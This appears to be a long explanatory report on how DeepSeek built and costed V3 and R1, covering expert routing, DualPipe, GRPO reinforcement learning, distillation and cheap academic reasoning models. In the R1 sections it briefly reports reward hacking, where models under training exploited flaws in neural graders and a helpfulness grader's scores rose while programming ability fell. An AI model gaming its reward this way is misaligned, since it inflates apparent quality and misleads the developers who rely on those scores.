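V3 is far too large for one GPU, so DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 selectable experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines, with four experts on each GPU. A token's eight experts are usually on other GPUs, so in each of the 58 layers its vector must be sent to them and the results sent back.

Epoch AI estimated how long this would take if DeepSeek did nothing clever. Each vector has 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes and goes to 8 experts in 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens:

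2 bytes × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

Epoch AI assumed that all of this traffic would use InfiniBand, the network between machines, at 50 gigabytes per second for each of the 2,048 GPUs. At that rate, sending the data out in the forward pass would take 11 days and 7 hours. The results also have to return, and the backward pass repeats both transfers. Epoch AI concluded that the traffic alone could easily take longer than the 54 or 55 days that pretraining took.

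Inside each machine, eight GPUs communicate over NVLink, which Nvidia slowed down in the H800. By Epoch AI's figures, the H800's NVLink carries around 100 gigabytes per second in a common operation, compared with 225 on the H100. That should still be several times as fast as InfiniBand, so DeepSeek tried to keep as much traffic as possible inside the machines.

Node-limited routing does this by limiting how many machines, or nodes, each token can be sent to. For each token, the router ranks the eight machines by the scores of their best experts, then picks all eight experts from the top four. The token's vector therefore crosses InfiniBand at most four times, once per machine, and NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs. DeepSeek also sends vectors to the experts in 8-bit form, though the results come back in 16-bit form. On Epoch AI's assumptions, sending the vectors then takes under 3 days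 and returning the results takes under 6. Doubling both to include the backward pass gives about 17 days, which is much easier to hide within a 54-day run.

DeepSeek hid the rest with a schedule called DualPipe. Like many large training runs, V3's split the model's layers into stages on different GPUs, in this case 16 stages, and passed small groups of texts from one stage to the next, as on an assembly line. GPUs in this arrangement sit idle while the line fills and empties, and also while they wait for data to arrive. DualPipe divides the work on each group into four steps: computing attention, sending data to the experts, running the experts and sending the results back. It then pairs a group on its forward pass with another on its backward pass, so that the GPUs can work on one while the other's data is in transit. It also feeds texts in from both ends of the line, which shortens the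 idle periods.

DualPipe requires two copies of the parameters because it feeds data from both ends of the pipeline, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) cites later work showing that this part of the design was unnecessary. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for moving data, so about 15% of them did no model arithmetic. On an H100, which has faster links, some of this effort might not have been worthwhile.

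Other developers already overlapped communication with computation, and DeepSeek-V2 had limited routing more strictly, sending each token to experts on at most three GPUs. V3 was new in combining the two techniques and in how much hand-written software it used to do so. DeepSeek has not published a run without DualPipe, so nobody outside the company knows how much time it saved.

### Why nobody can divide up the gain

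V3 still needs some account of what contributed most, and DeepSeek's earlier models allow a rough one. The V2 paper gives the GPU-hours that both V2 and DeepSeek 67B needed for each trillion tokens on H800s. The speeds below come from the rule of 6 operations per active parameter per token:

| Model | Active parameters | GPU-hours per trillion tokens | Operations per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
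| DeepSeek 67B | 67 billion | 300,600 | 371 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 172,800 | 203 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 180,000 | 343 trillion |

When DeepSeek moved from an ordinary model to a mixture of experts with V2, arithmetic per token fell by more than two thirds, but GPU-hours per token fell by only 42.5% because the chips ran at little more than half their earlier speed. V3 recovered most of the lost speed. It did 1.7 times as much arithmetic per GPU-hour as V2, or about 1.5 times with attention included. At V2's speed, V3's pretraining would have taken about 4.5 million GPU-hours and cost $9 million, instead of the $5.3 million DeepSeek reported.

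The engineering introduced with V3 probably saved a few million dollars. That saving can't be divided between 8-bit arithmetic and the communication schedule, because 8-bit numbers speed up the arithmetic and also halve part of the communication traffic. V3's larger matrices would have kept the GPUs busier even without these changes.

The techniques that affect quality are even harder to separate. DeepSeek measured them in different units (prediction error for 8-bit training, test scores for predicting two tokens ahead) and on models trained on a tenth or less of V3's training text. Small gains measured one at a time may not add up when the techniques are combined. Better training data may also have contributed, but no one has published an experiment that trains V3's design on another company's text. Only a series of full-size runs, each with one technique removed, would show how much each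 technique contributed, and each run would cost about as much as V3.

DeepSeek hasn't separated these effects for its newer models either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on V3's successor, describes V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens. Its training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of six, a quarter less than V3's. V4-Flash's base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most tests. DeepSeek credits the improvement to the design, the data and the training method together.

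### What later models kept

DeepSeek kept the experts in V4 but changed almost everything around them. V4-Pro stores 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Each token uses 6 of the 384 experts in a layer, plus a shared one, and DeepSeek still balances the load across experts with the bias and a slight penalty. V3 had trained without serious incident, but at V4's size the prediction error jumped repeatedly. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. This slowed training by about 20% while it was on, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump.

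V4 replaces latent attention with a method that also compresses across tokens, merging every 4 tokens into one cache entry in some layers and every 128 in others. With a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's and, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), about 2% of the size that a common form of grouped-query attention would need.

V4 predicts two tokens ahead in the same way as V3, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model pretrained to predict only the next token. DeepSeek then adds a module for guessing ahead and trains it with the rest of the model frozen. This keeps the faster generation but loses whatever the second prediction contributed to learning, so DeepSeek probably no longer considers that contribution essential.

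The evidence on 8-bit training is less direct. Hugging Face lists V4's base models as stored entirely in 8-bit form, and DeepSeek built V4's training software on V3's, but neither fact proves that pretraining used 8-bit arithmetic throughout. DeepSeek has kept an adjusted version of DualPipe but dropped the limit on how many machines a token can visit. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that V4's GPUs process experts in small waves, computing one wave while the data for the next arrives. Communication within a layer takes less time than the arithmetic, so it need not add to the layer's running time.

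Other companies adopted parts of the design. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is the most similar, with latent attention and a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. But Moonshot's engineers stored some numbers in 8-bit form without using 8-bit arithmetic, because early trials had suggested a risk to quality, and they avoided DualPipe because of the memory it needs. GLM-4.5, from another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, adopted the balancing bias and the extra prediction module but kept grouped-query attention. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model has no shared expert and balances its loads with a penalty over a large batch, a method similar to one that had performed as well as the bias in DeepSeek's tests. Apertus and Olmo 3, also from 2025, use no experts.

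## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and R1's $294,000

R1 and V3 both start from V3-Base, so they differ only in post-training. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to V3-Base, without the usual worked examples. The training used questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek then trained R1 in a longer series of stages, using R1-Zero's answers as a source of training data.

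### Sixteen answers to one question

The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. "Policy" is the usual term for the model being trained. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. A program then gives each answer a reward. In mathematics, the model must put its final result in a box, and the program awards 1 if it matches the known result and 0 if it doesn't. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code on test cases. A second reward of equal weight goes to answers that keep the reasoning and the final result in separately marked sections.

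DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to check automatically. It also did not use a neural network to grade answers to the reasoning questions, because during long training a model tends to find answers that exploit the grader's flaws, a problem known as reward hacking.

A correct answer to an easy question is little evidence of good reasoning, so GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, as *DeepSeek-R1* sets out:

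Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r₁₆) ÷ standard deviation of r₁ … r₁₆

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is called its advantage. Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a larger advantage has a larger effect.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward for formatting is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be about 3.9, so a rare success has a much stronger effect. If all 16 were right, or all 16 wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

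To keep the training stable, DeepSeek capped how much an update could gain from changing a token's probability and added a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. It replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. This value network is usually about as large as the model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward is also hard to estimate when the model may reverse its reasoning halfway through. GRPO replaces the value network with the group's average reward.

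DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a 16-billion-parameter model in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it needs less computation and tuning.

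### What R1-Zero learned

Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers. The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek measured progress on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. The score rose from 15.6% for V3-Base, the starting model, to 77.9% for R1-Zero. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7%.

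The answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. At step 8,200 it doubled the cap on answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent over the run. Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels were above 90% early in the run.

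DeepSeek presents the growing use of such words as a sign of self-reflection. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, doubts this in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces the dead ends in a successful answer along with the useful steps. Kambhampati therefore doesn't think the written reasoning reliably shows how the model reached its result. His objection doesn't affect the gain in accuracy.

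### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and the model was weak at writing and general conversation because it had trained only on checkable questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages.

DeepSeek first collected a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, mostly by sampling answers from R1-Zero, keeping the correct ones and having V3 rewrite them, with people checking the style. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples, a step it calls the cold start. In the second stage, it repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered programming scores, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the text easier to read.

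For the third stage, DeepSeek had the new model answer many questions several times each and kept only the correct answers. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation, partly reused from V3's post-training. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples for two or three passes. The examples average 5,355 tokens and total 4.3 billion. At V3's pretraining speed, even three passes would take about 2,300 GPU-hours and cost less than $5,000.

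The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable questions and ordinary requests. Ordinary requests have no answer to check, so here DeepSeek did use neural networks as graders, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It limited them to the final 400 steps because longer use led to reward hacking. In one trial, the helpfulness grader's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

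DeepSeek's scores for the three finished models show what the extra stages achieved:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

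Nearly all the improvement in mathematics came from R1-Zero's plain reinforcement learning. The later stages mostly restored the general abilities that R1-Zero lacked, though they also greatly improved programming. R1 scored slightly lower than R1-Zero in science.

### Rebuilding the $294,000

DeepSeek broke down R1's cost in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, eight months after releasing the model, and again assumed $2 per GPU-hour:

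| Stage | GPUs and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 for 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The sums are right, but DeepSeek says R1's own training took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", and four full days are 96 hours. With 96 hours, the total would be about $311,000. More than two thirds of the cost was for R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek then used as a source of examples. The table leaves out earlier trials, including some with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

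The larger omission from the $294,000 is the cost of training V3-Base, the model R1 was built on. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* presented the figure to the public as the cost of the whole model and "much lower than figures reported for U.S. rivals". Scientific American correctly reported that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Adding the $5.576 million from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a total of $5.87 million, of which R1's own stages make up 5%.

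About $10,000 of that sum paid for V3's own post-training, which R1 did not inherit. The two projects can't be fully separated, though, because DeepSeek used R1-series models to produce reasoning examples for V3's post-training and used V3 to rewrite and grade examples for R1. The combined figure is therefore better to quote for either model's reasoning ability. Like the two figures it adds together, it covers only successful final runs.

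### How slowly the chips worked

Epoch AI had estimated the cost of R1's reinforcement learning in January 2025, when DeepSeek had not yet published the number of questions per step or answers per question. Epoch AI took both from DeepSeek's earlier work and named them as the biggest uncertainty in its calculation. Its estimate for the R1-Zero run can now be set beside the real one:

| | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's later figures |
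|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost | about $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch AI assumed about 100 times too many answers, but its cost estimate was only five times too high, so the chips must have run more slowly than it assumed. It expected them to be as busy as in pretraining, with a utilisation of 23% by its method. If DeepSeek needed a fifth of the GPU-hours for a hundredth of the answers, each GPU-hour produced a twentieth of what Epoch AI expected, which implies a utilisation of a little over 1%. Epoch AI also gave a rough figure of $1 million for everything between V3 and R1, a little over three times the $294,000.

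This is a derivation, since DeepSeek has not published its utilisation for reinforcement learning. It rests on Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per answer and its count of 8 operations per active parameter per token, 4 to generate the token and 4 for the backward pass:

5.3 million answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ operations

Spread over 101,000 GPU-hours, that is about 17 trillion operations per second for each GPU, compared with 343 trillion in V3's pretraining.

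Both assumptions are probably too low. Answers became longer late in the run, which also made attention take more compute, and DeepSeek's software also had to pass each answer through the reference copy. With 8,000 tokens per answer and 14 operations per parameter, the speed would be about 60 trillion operations per second and the utilisation 4%. The chips would still have run at less than a fifth of their pretraining speed.

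Epoch AI calculated that reinforcement learning would cost as much as pretraining only if utilisation fell to about 5%, which it called unrealistic. Utilisation apparently did fall that far, but the cost stayed small because the run was much smaller than Epoch AI had thought. Its overestimates of utilisation and run size largely cancelled out.

The most likely cause is that a model writes an answer one token at a time. DeepSeek generated answers in rounds of 8,192, or 16 for each GPU, and then used each round for 16 training steps. The run had 650 rounds, averaging 18 minutes each. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek served R1 to users at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes to write, and one of 65,536 tokens takes 22. A few very long answers could delay a round while GPUs with shorter ones had little to do. DeepSeek used V3's module for predicting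 a token ahead to shorten the wait for the longest answers.

The run therefore looks much larger in GPU-hours than in operations. R1-Zero took about 4% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining but, on these estimates, only 0.2% to 0.7% as many operations.

### Why the base model had to be good

DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves without becoming more accurate. The method started to work when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters.

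Kambhampati argues that a group of answers that are all wrong carries no signal, so the model must already guess correctly fairly often. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a problem, which was V3-Base's average on AIME, all 16 answers in a group will be wrong only about 7% of the time. If its chance is 1%, all 16 will be wrong 85% of the time, and most of the computation will be wasted.

A small model can evidently improve too if it is already good enough at the subject, so size isn't the whole explanation. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* also describes a run on Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's small mathematics model. After about 10,000 steps it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had post-trained in the ordinary way. But it ended far below R1-Zero, as did a general 32-billion-parameter model, which reached 47% after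 a run of similar length. So $294,000 was enough to produce R1 only because DeepSeek had already spent more than $5 million on a strong base model.

### The crossover point

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei argued that R1 was much less interesting than V3 as engineering and had probably been very cheap to make once V3 existed. He wrote that developers had long improved models mainly by spending more on pretraining. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a newer method, and every company was still spending little on it. At that stage, he argued, raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains".

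Amodei called this a crossover point. He argued that, for a short time, any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model, because the leaders had not yet spent much on the new training stage. He expected that to end as they worked to raise their spending on it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

R1's published cost of $294,000 fitted the first half of the argument well, since it lies between Amodei's two example sums. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* takes a similar view of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to the new kind of training, not to a large increase in training compute.

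Evidence for the second half has accumulated since. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, reports that OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. OpenAI didn't explain which compute its chart counted, but Epoch AI argues that it must be reinforcement learning alone. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 405B, took 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning, about as many GPU-hours as all of R1's stages combined.

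By October 2025, researchers were spending that much on experiments. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance improves with more reinforcement learning. One run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, took 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as R1-Zero's training.

DeepSeek also raised its own spending. Its post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, about twice R1's share. If the pretraining cost here is that of the original V3, the budget was more than $530,000, still far less than the sums Amodei had in mind.

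Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, went much further in 2026. Its Composer 2.5 model starts from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and Cursor puts 85% of the total compute into the training it added. Some of that was further pretraining, so the share of reinforcement learning is lower, but the proportions are still nearly the reverse of R1's. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes 25 times as many artificially generated tasks as for the previous version, and attempts at a single task that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Composer also complicates Amodei's argument, because a company without its own base model could still compete by taking an open one and paying for the later stage.

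The largest developers' shift toward reinforcement learning is better documented than their spending on it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone. This is an outside account, and none of these sources gives a dollar figure for reinforcement learning at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Amodei's figure of hundreds of millions is plausible but unconfirmed.

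Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would match that of the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of overall training compute, about fourfold a year. But the forecast relied partly on Epoch AI's own estimate for R1, 6 × 10²³ operations, which now looks 30 to 100 times too high. Correcting the estimate would make the date roughly five to ten months later at the same growth rate. It would also mean that reasoning models started from an even lower base than Epoch AI thought, which strengthens Amodei's point about how early the field was.

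How long such growth can keep improving models is disputed. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used OpenAI's published charts to estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model generate 100 times as many tokens. He concludes that the large increases were possible only because reinforcement learning started from such a low level, and that they will soon become impractical.

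Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate relies on a few points read from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It adds that better methods have probably raised the returns since o1 and o3. In one comparison it cites, a newer training recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute, though at a far smaller scale than OpenAI's runs.

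## Small models: distillation and long training

DeepSeek's smallest trial models had gained little from reinforcement learning, but one of the six smaller models it released alongside R1, with 7 billion parameters, solved more than half of the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek made all six by distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. A developer can also strengthen a small model by training it on far more text than its size would seem to justify. Most of the good small models of 2025 benefited from both methods, and the $30 and $50 figures in headlines about reasoning models excluded the cost of developing the teacher and of training on all that text.

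### Learning from R1's answers

Distillation originally trained the student to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which required access to the teacher's internals. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" 60%, "so" 30% and "because" 1%. The finished text might contain only "therefore", but the probabilities also show that "so" would have done almost as well and that "because" would probably have been a mistake. Quanta Magazine notes that outsiders can't get this information from a closed model such as o1. They can still ask it questions and train a student on the answers.

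DeepSeek used this simpler method even though it had full access to R1. It took the 800,000 or so examples it had already made for R1's own fine-tuning, most of them written by an intermediate version of R1, and trained six existing open-weight models on them for two or three passes. About 395,000 of the examples were mathematics and 211,000 were programming. The training task was the same as in pretraining. Four of the students came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives their scores, here with R1's own for comparison (LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems):

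| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.3 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

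DeepSeek called it remarkable that a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters could beat the best closed models in mathematics. The closed models in that comparison were GPT-4o, which scored 9.3% on AIME, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 16.0%. Neither is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1-mini, which is one, scored 63.6%. The small model was also far behind GPT-4o and Sonnet on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where they scored 49.9% and 65.0%. DeepSeek built it on a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so its AIME score is weak evidence of its general ability.

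The starting model seems to matter as well as the size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, but better in science. None of the six students matched R1 on any of these tests. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the students substantially, but it stopped after fine-tuning and left that step to others.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

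DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion student could have done as well without a teacher. It took the same Qwen2.5-32B base model and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions, using the method that had produced R1-Zero:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
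| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation easily outperformed reinforcement learning and probably took less computation. With 512 answers per step, the reinforcement learning run produced about 5 million answers. Assuming 4,000 tokens per answer, the average Epoch AI assumed for R1, and 8 operations per parameter per token, the run needed roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations. Fine-tuning on R1's examples needed at most about half as many. The gap in GPU-hours would be wider, because chips perform fewer operations per second when a model is generating text.

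One likely reason is that each worked example gives the student more information, with a separate target at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives a single reward for a whole answer. The student also doesn't have to find a correct solution by itself before it can learn from one.

DeepSeek's result is best read as a comparison of two particular training recipes at modest expense, and it does not establish 47% as the limit for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, built from the same base with a longer programme of reinforcement learning, and reported about 79.5% on AIME 2024, almost exactly R1's score. Alibaba did not use reinforcement learning alone, however. It began from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on some examples of reasoning, and did not publish where they came from.

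Alibaba reached a similar conclusion with its next family of models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) describes putting the largest dense model and the largest mixture-of-experts model through four stages of post-training, then distilling the smaller models from them. The small models first trained on the large models' answers. Each small model then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities at every token towards the large model's. This second step, called on-policy distillation, corrects mistakes the small model itself makes. It gave better results than the four stages, with a tenth of the GPU-hours.

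That saving depends on already having the teacher. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), the report on a small model for Chinese school mathematics, argues that distillation has hidden costs because a developer has to either pay for the teacher's answers or host the teacher. On-policy distillation from a model as large as R1 would need at least one extra server throughout training. The developers of Confucius3-Math used only reinforcement learning in post-training, which took 13,109 H800-hours and cost about $26,000.

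Generating the examples can take far more compute than training on them. *MedPsy* (2026), which describes two medical models based on Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, reports its compute in unusual detail. Supervised fine-tuning took about 100 H100-hours and reinforcement learning about 150, but generating the data took about 8,000. With trials, failed runs and evaluation, the whole project used about 30,000 H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the supervised fine-tuning comes to $200 and the project to $60,000. DeepSeek avoided most of this expense for its six students because it had already made the examples for R1, at a stated cost of $10,000.

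### Reasoning models for $20, $30 and $450

Several university groups published much cheaper projects in January and February 2025. The best known are Sky-T1 and TinyZero, both from the University of California, Berkeley, and s1, from Stanford and the University of Washington.

| Project | Starting model | Training material | Hardware | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 answers from QwQ-32B-Preview | 8 H100s for 19 hours | $450 |
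| TinyZero | A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model | A number game, with no teacher | 2 H200s | $30 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 answers from Google's Gemini | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | about $20 |

In *Sky-T1*, NovaSky collected answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, discarded the wrong ones, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite the rest in a consistent format. Fine-tuning on these answers raised the starting model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for QwQ and 40.0% for o1-preview, the first public version of o1. NovaSky claimed that Sky-T1 matched o1-preview on popular reasoning and coding tests, but it scored much lower on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (56.8% against 75.2%).

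In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few training examples would be enough. They began with 59,029 questions, had Gemini answer them all, and removed any that two ordinary Qwen models could already solve. From the rest, they picked 1,000 that covered 50 subject areas and had long chains of reasoning. They also introduced budget forcing, a technique used after training. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model often then finds its mistake.

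Fine-tuning raised the score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%, and budget forcing raised it to 56.7%. The second gain amounts to only two problems, because AIME 2024 has 30. The scores are noisy in other ways too, since NovaSky measured 16.7% for the same starting model that scored 26.7% here. The gain from fine-tuning is still too large to be measurement noise.

Choosing the examples carefully mattered more than having many. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the result with the chosen 1,000, and took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. Only 53.6% of the chosen answers were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model had already seen a great deal of reasoning during pretraining, and that fine-tuning only activated an ability it already had. If so, the $20 spent on fine-tuning paid for very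 little of the model's ability.

More examples and a better teacher still helped. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student, trained on about 800 times as many examples, scored 72.6%. Bespoke-32B, a model of the same size, was trained on 17,000 answers from R1 and scored 63.3%. Sky-T1, trained on the same number of answers from the weaker QwQ-32B-Preview, scored twenty points lower. The two projects also prepared their data differently, so the teacher may not account for the whole gap.

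Press coverage put s1's cost at under $50, and Bailey (2025), in *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model*, reports Muennighoff's estimate that renting the chips would cost about $20. That is consistent with 7 GPU-hours at $2 to $3 each, which come to between $14 and $21. However, "rival" overstates s1's performance. OpenAI's finished o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 59.6% for s1, and 74.4% on AIME 2024. The price also excludes Gemini's 59,000 answers and the grading, for which the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whether developers may train on the output of a competitor's model is disputed. The subtitle of Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* sensibly notes that copying existing models from their outputs is cheap, but improving on them probably isn't.

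TinyZero used no teacher and attempted much less. The researchers applied R1-Zero's method to a model with 3 billion parameters and a single task, the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model started with random attempts and learned to check its work and search for better solutions. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* opened by reporting that a team claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot for that price. The team had reproduced the training method, on a problem easy enough for a tiny model to solve occasionally by chance. TinyZero therefore doesn't contradict DeepSeek's failures with small models, which were on the harder problems of AIME.

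In NBC Miami's *As generative AI bubble fears grow*, Nina Singer, a machine learning scientist at the consultancy OneSix, points out that the $30 cost excludes the original training of Qwen, in which Alibaba had invested millions.

### The compute a cheap student inherits

The size of that omission is easy to estimate for the 32-billion student. Two or three passes over DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data make 8.6 to 12.9 billion:

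6 × 32 billion parameters × 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations

Alibaba had pretrained the base model on about 18 trillion tokens, half the 36 trillion it later used for Qwen3:

6 × 32 billion parameters × 18 trillion tokens ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Pretraining Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model therefore took 1,400 to 2,100 times as much computation as the fine-tuning. It also took slightly more than pretraining V3, which required 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Alibaba's model has about a twentieth as many parameters as V3, but V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters on each token, so the two models use similar amounts of computation per token, and Alibaba's was trained on more tokens.

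At $2 per GPU-hour and the speed V3's chips achieved, DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B would cost $2,700 to $4,000, and training the base model would cost $5.6 million, coincidentally the same as the well-known figure for V3. Both are estimates, because DeepSeek gives no cost for its six students and Alibaba gives none for Qwen2.5-32B. The gap is even wider for s1, whose fine-tuning took 7 GPU-hours, compared with about 2.8 million for its base model. TinyZero used a smaller base model, but training 3 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens still takes 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or about half a million dollars on the same assumptions.

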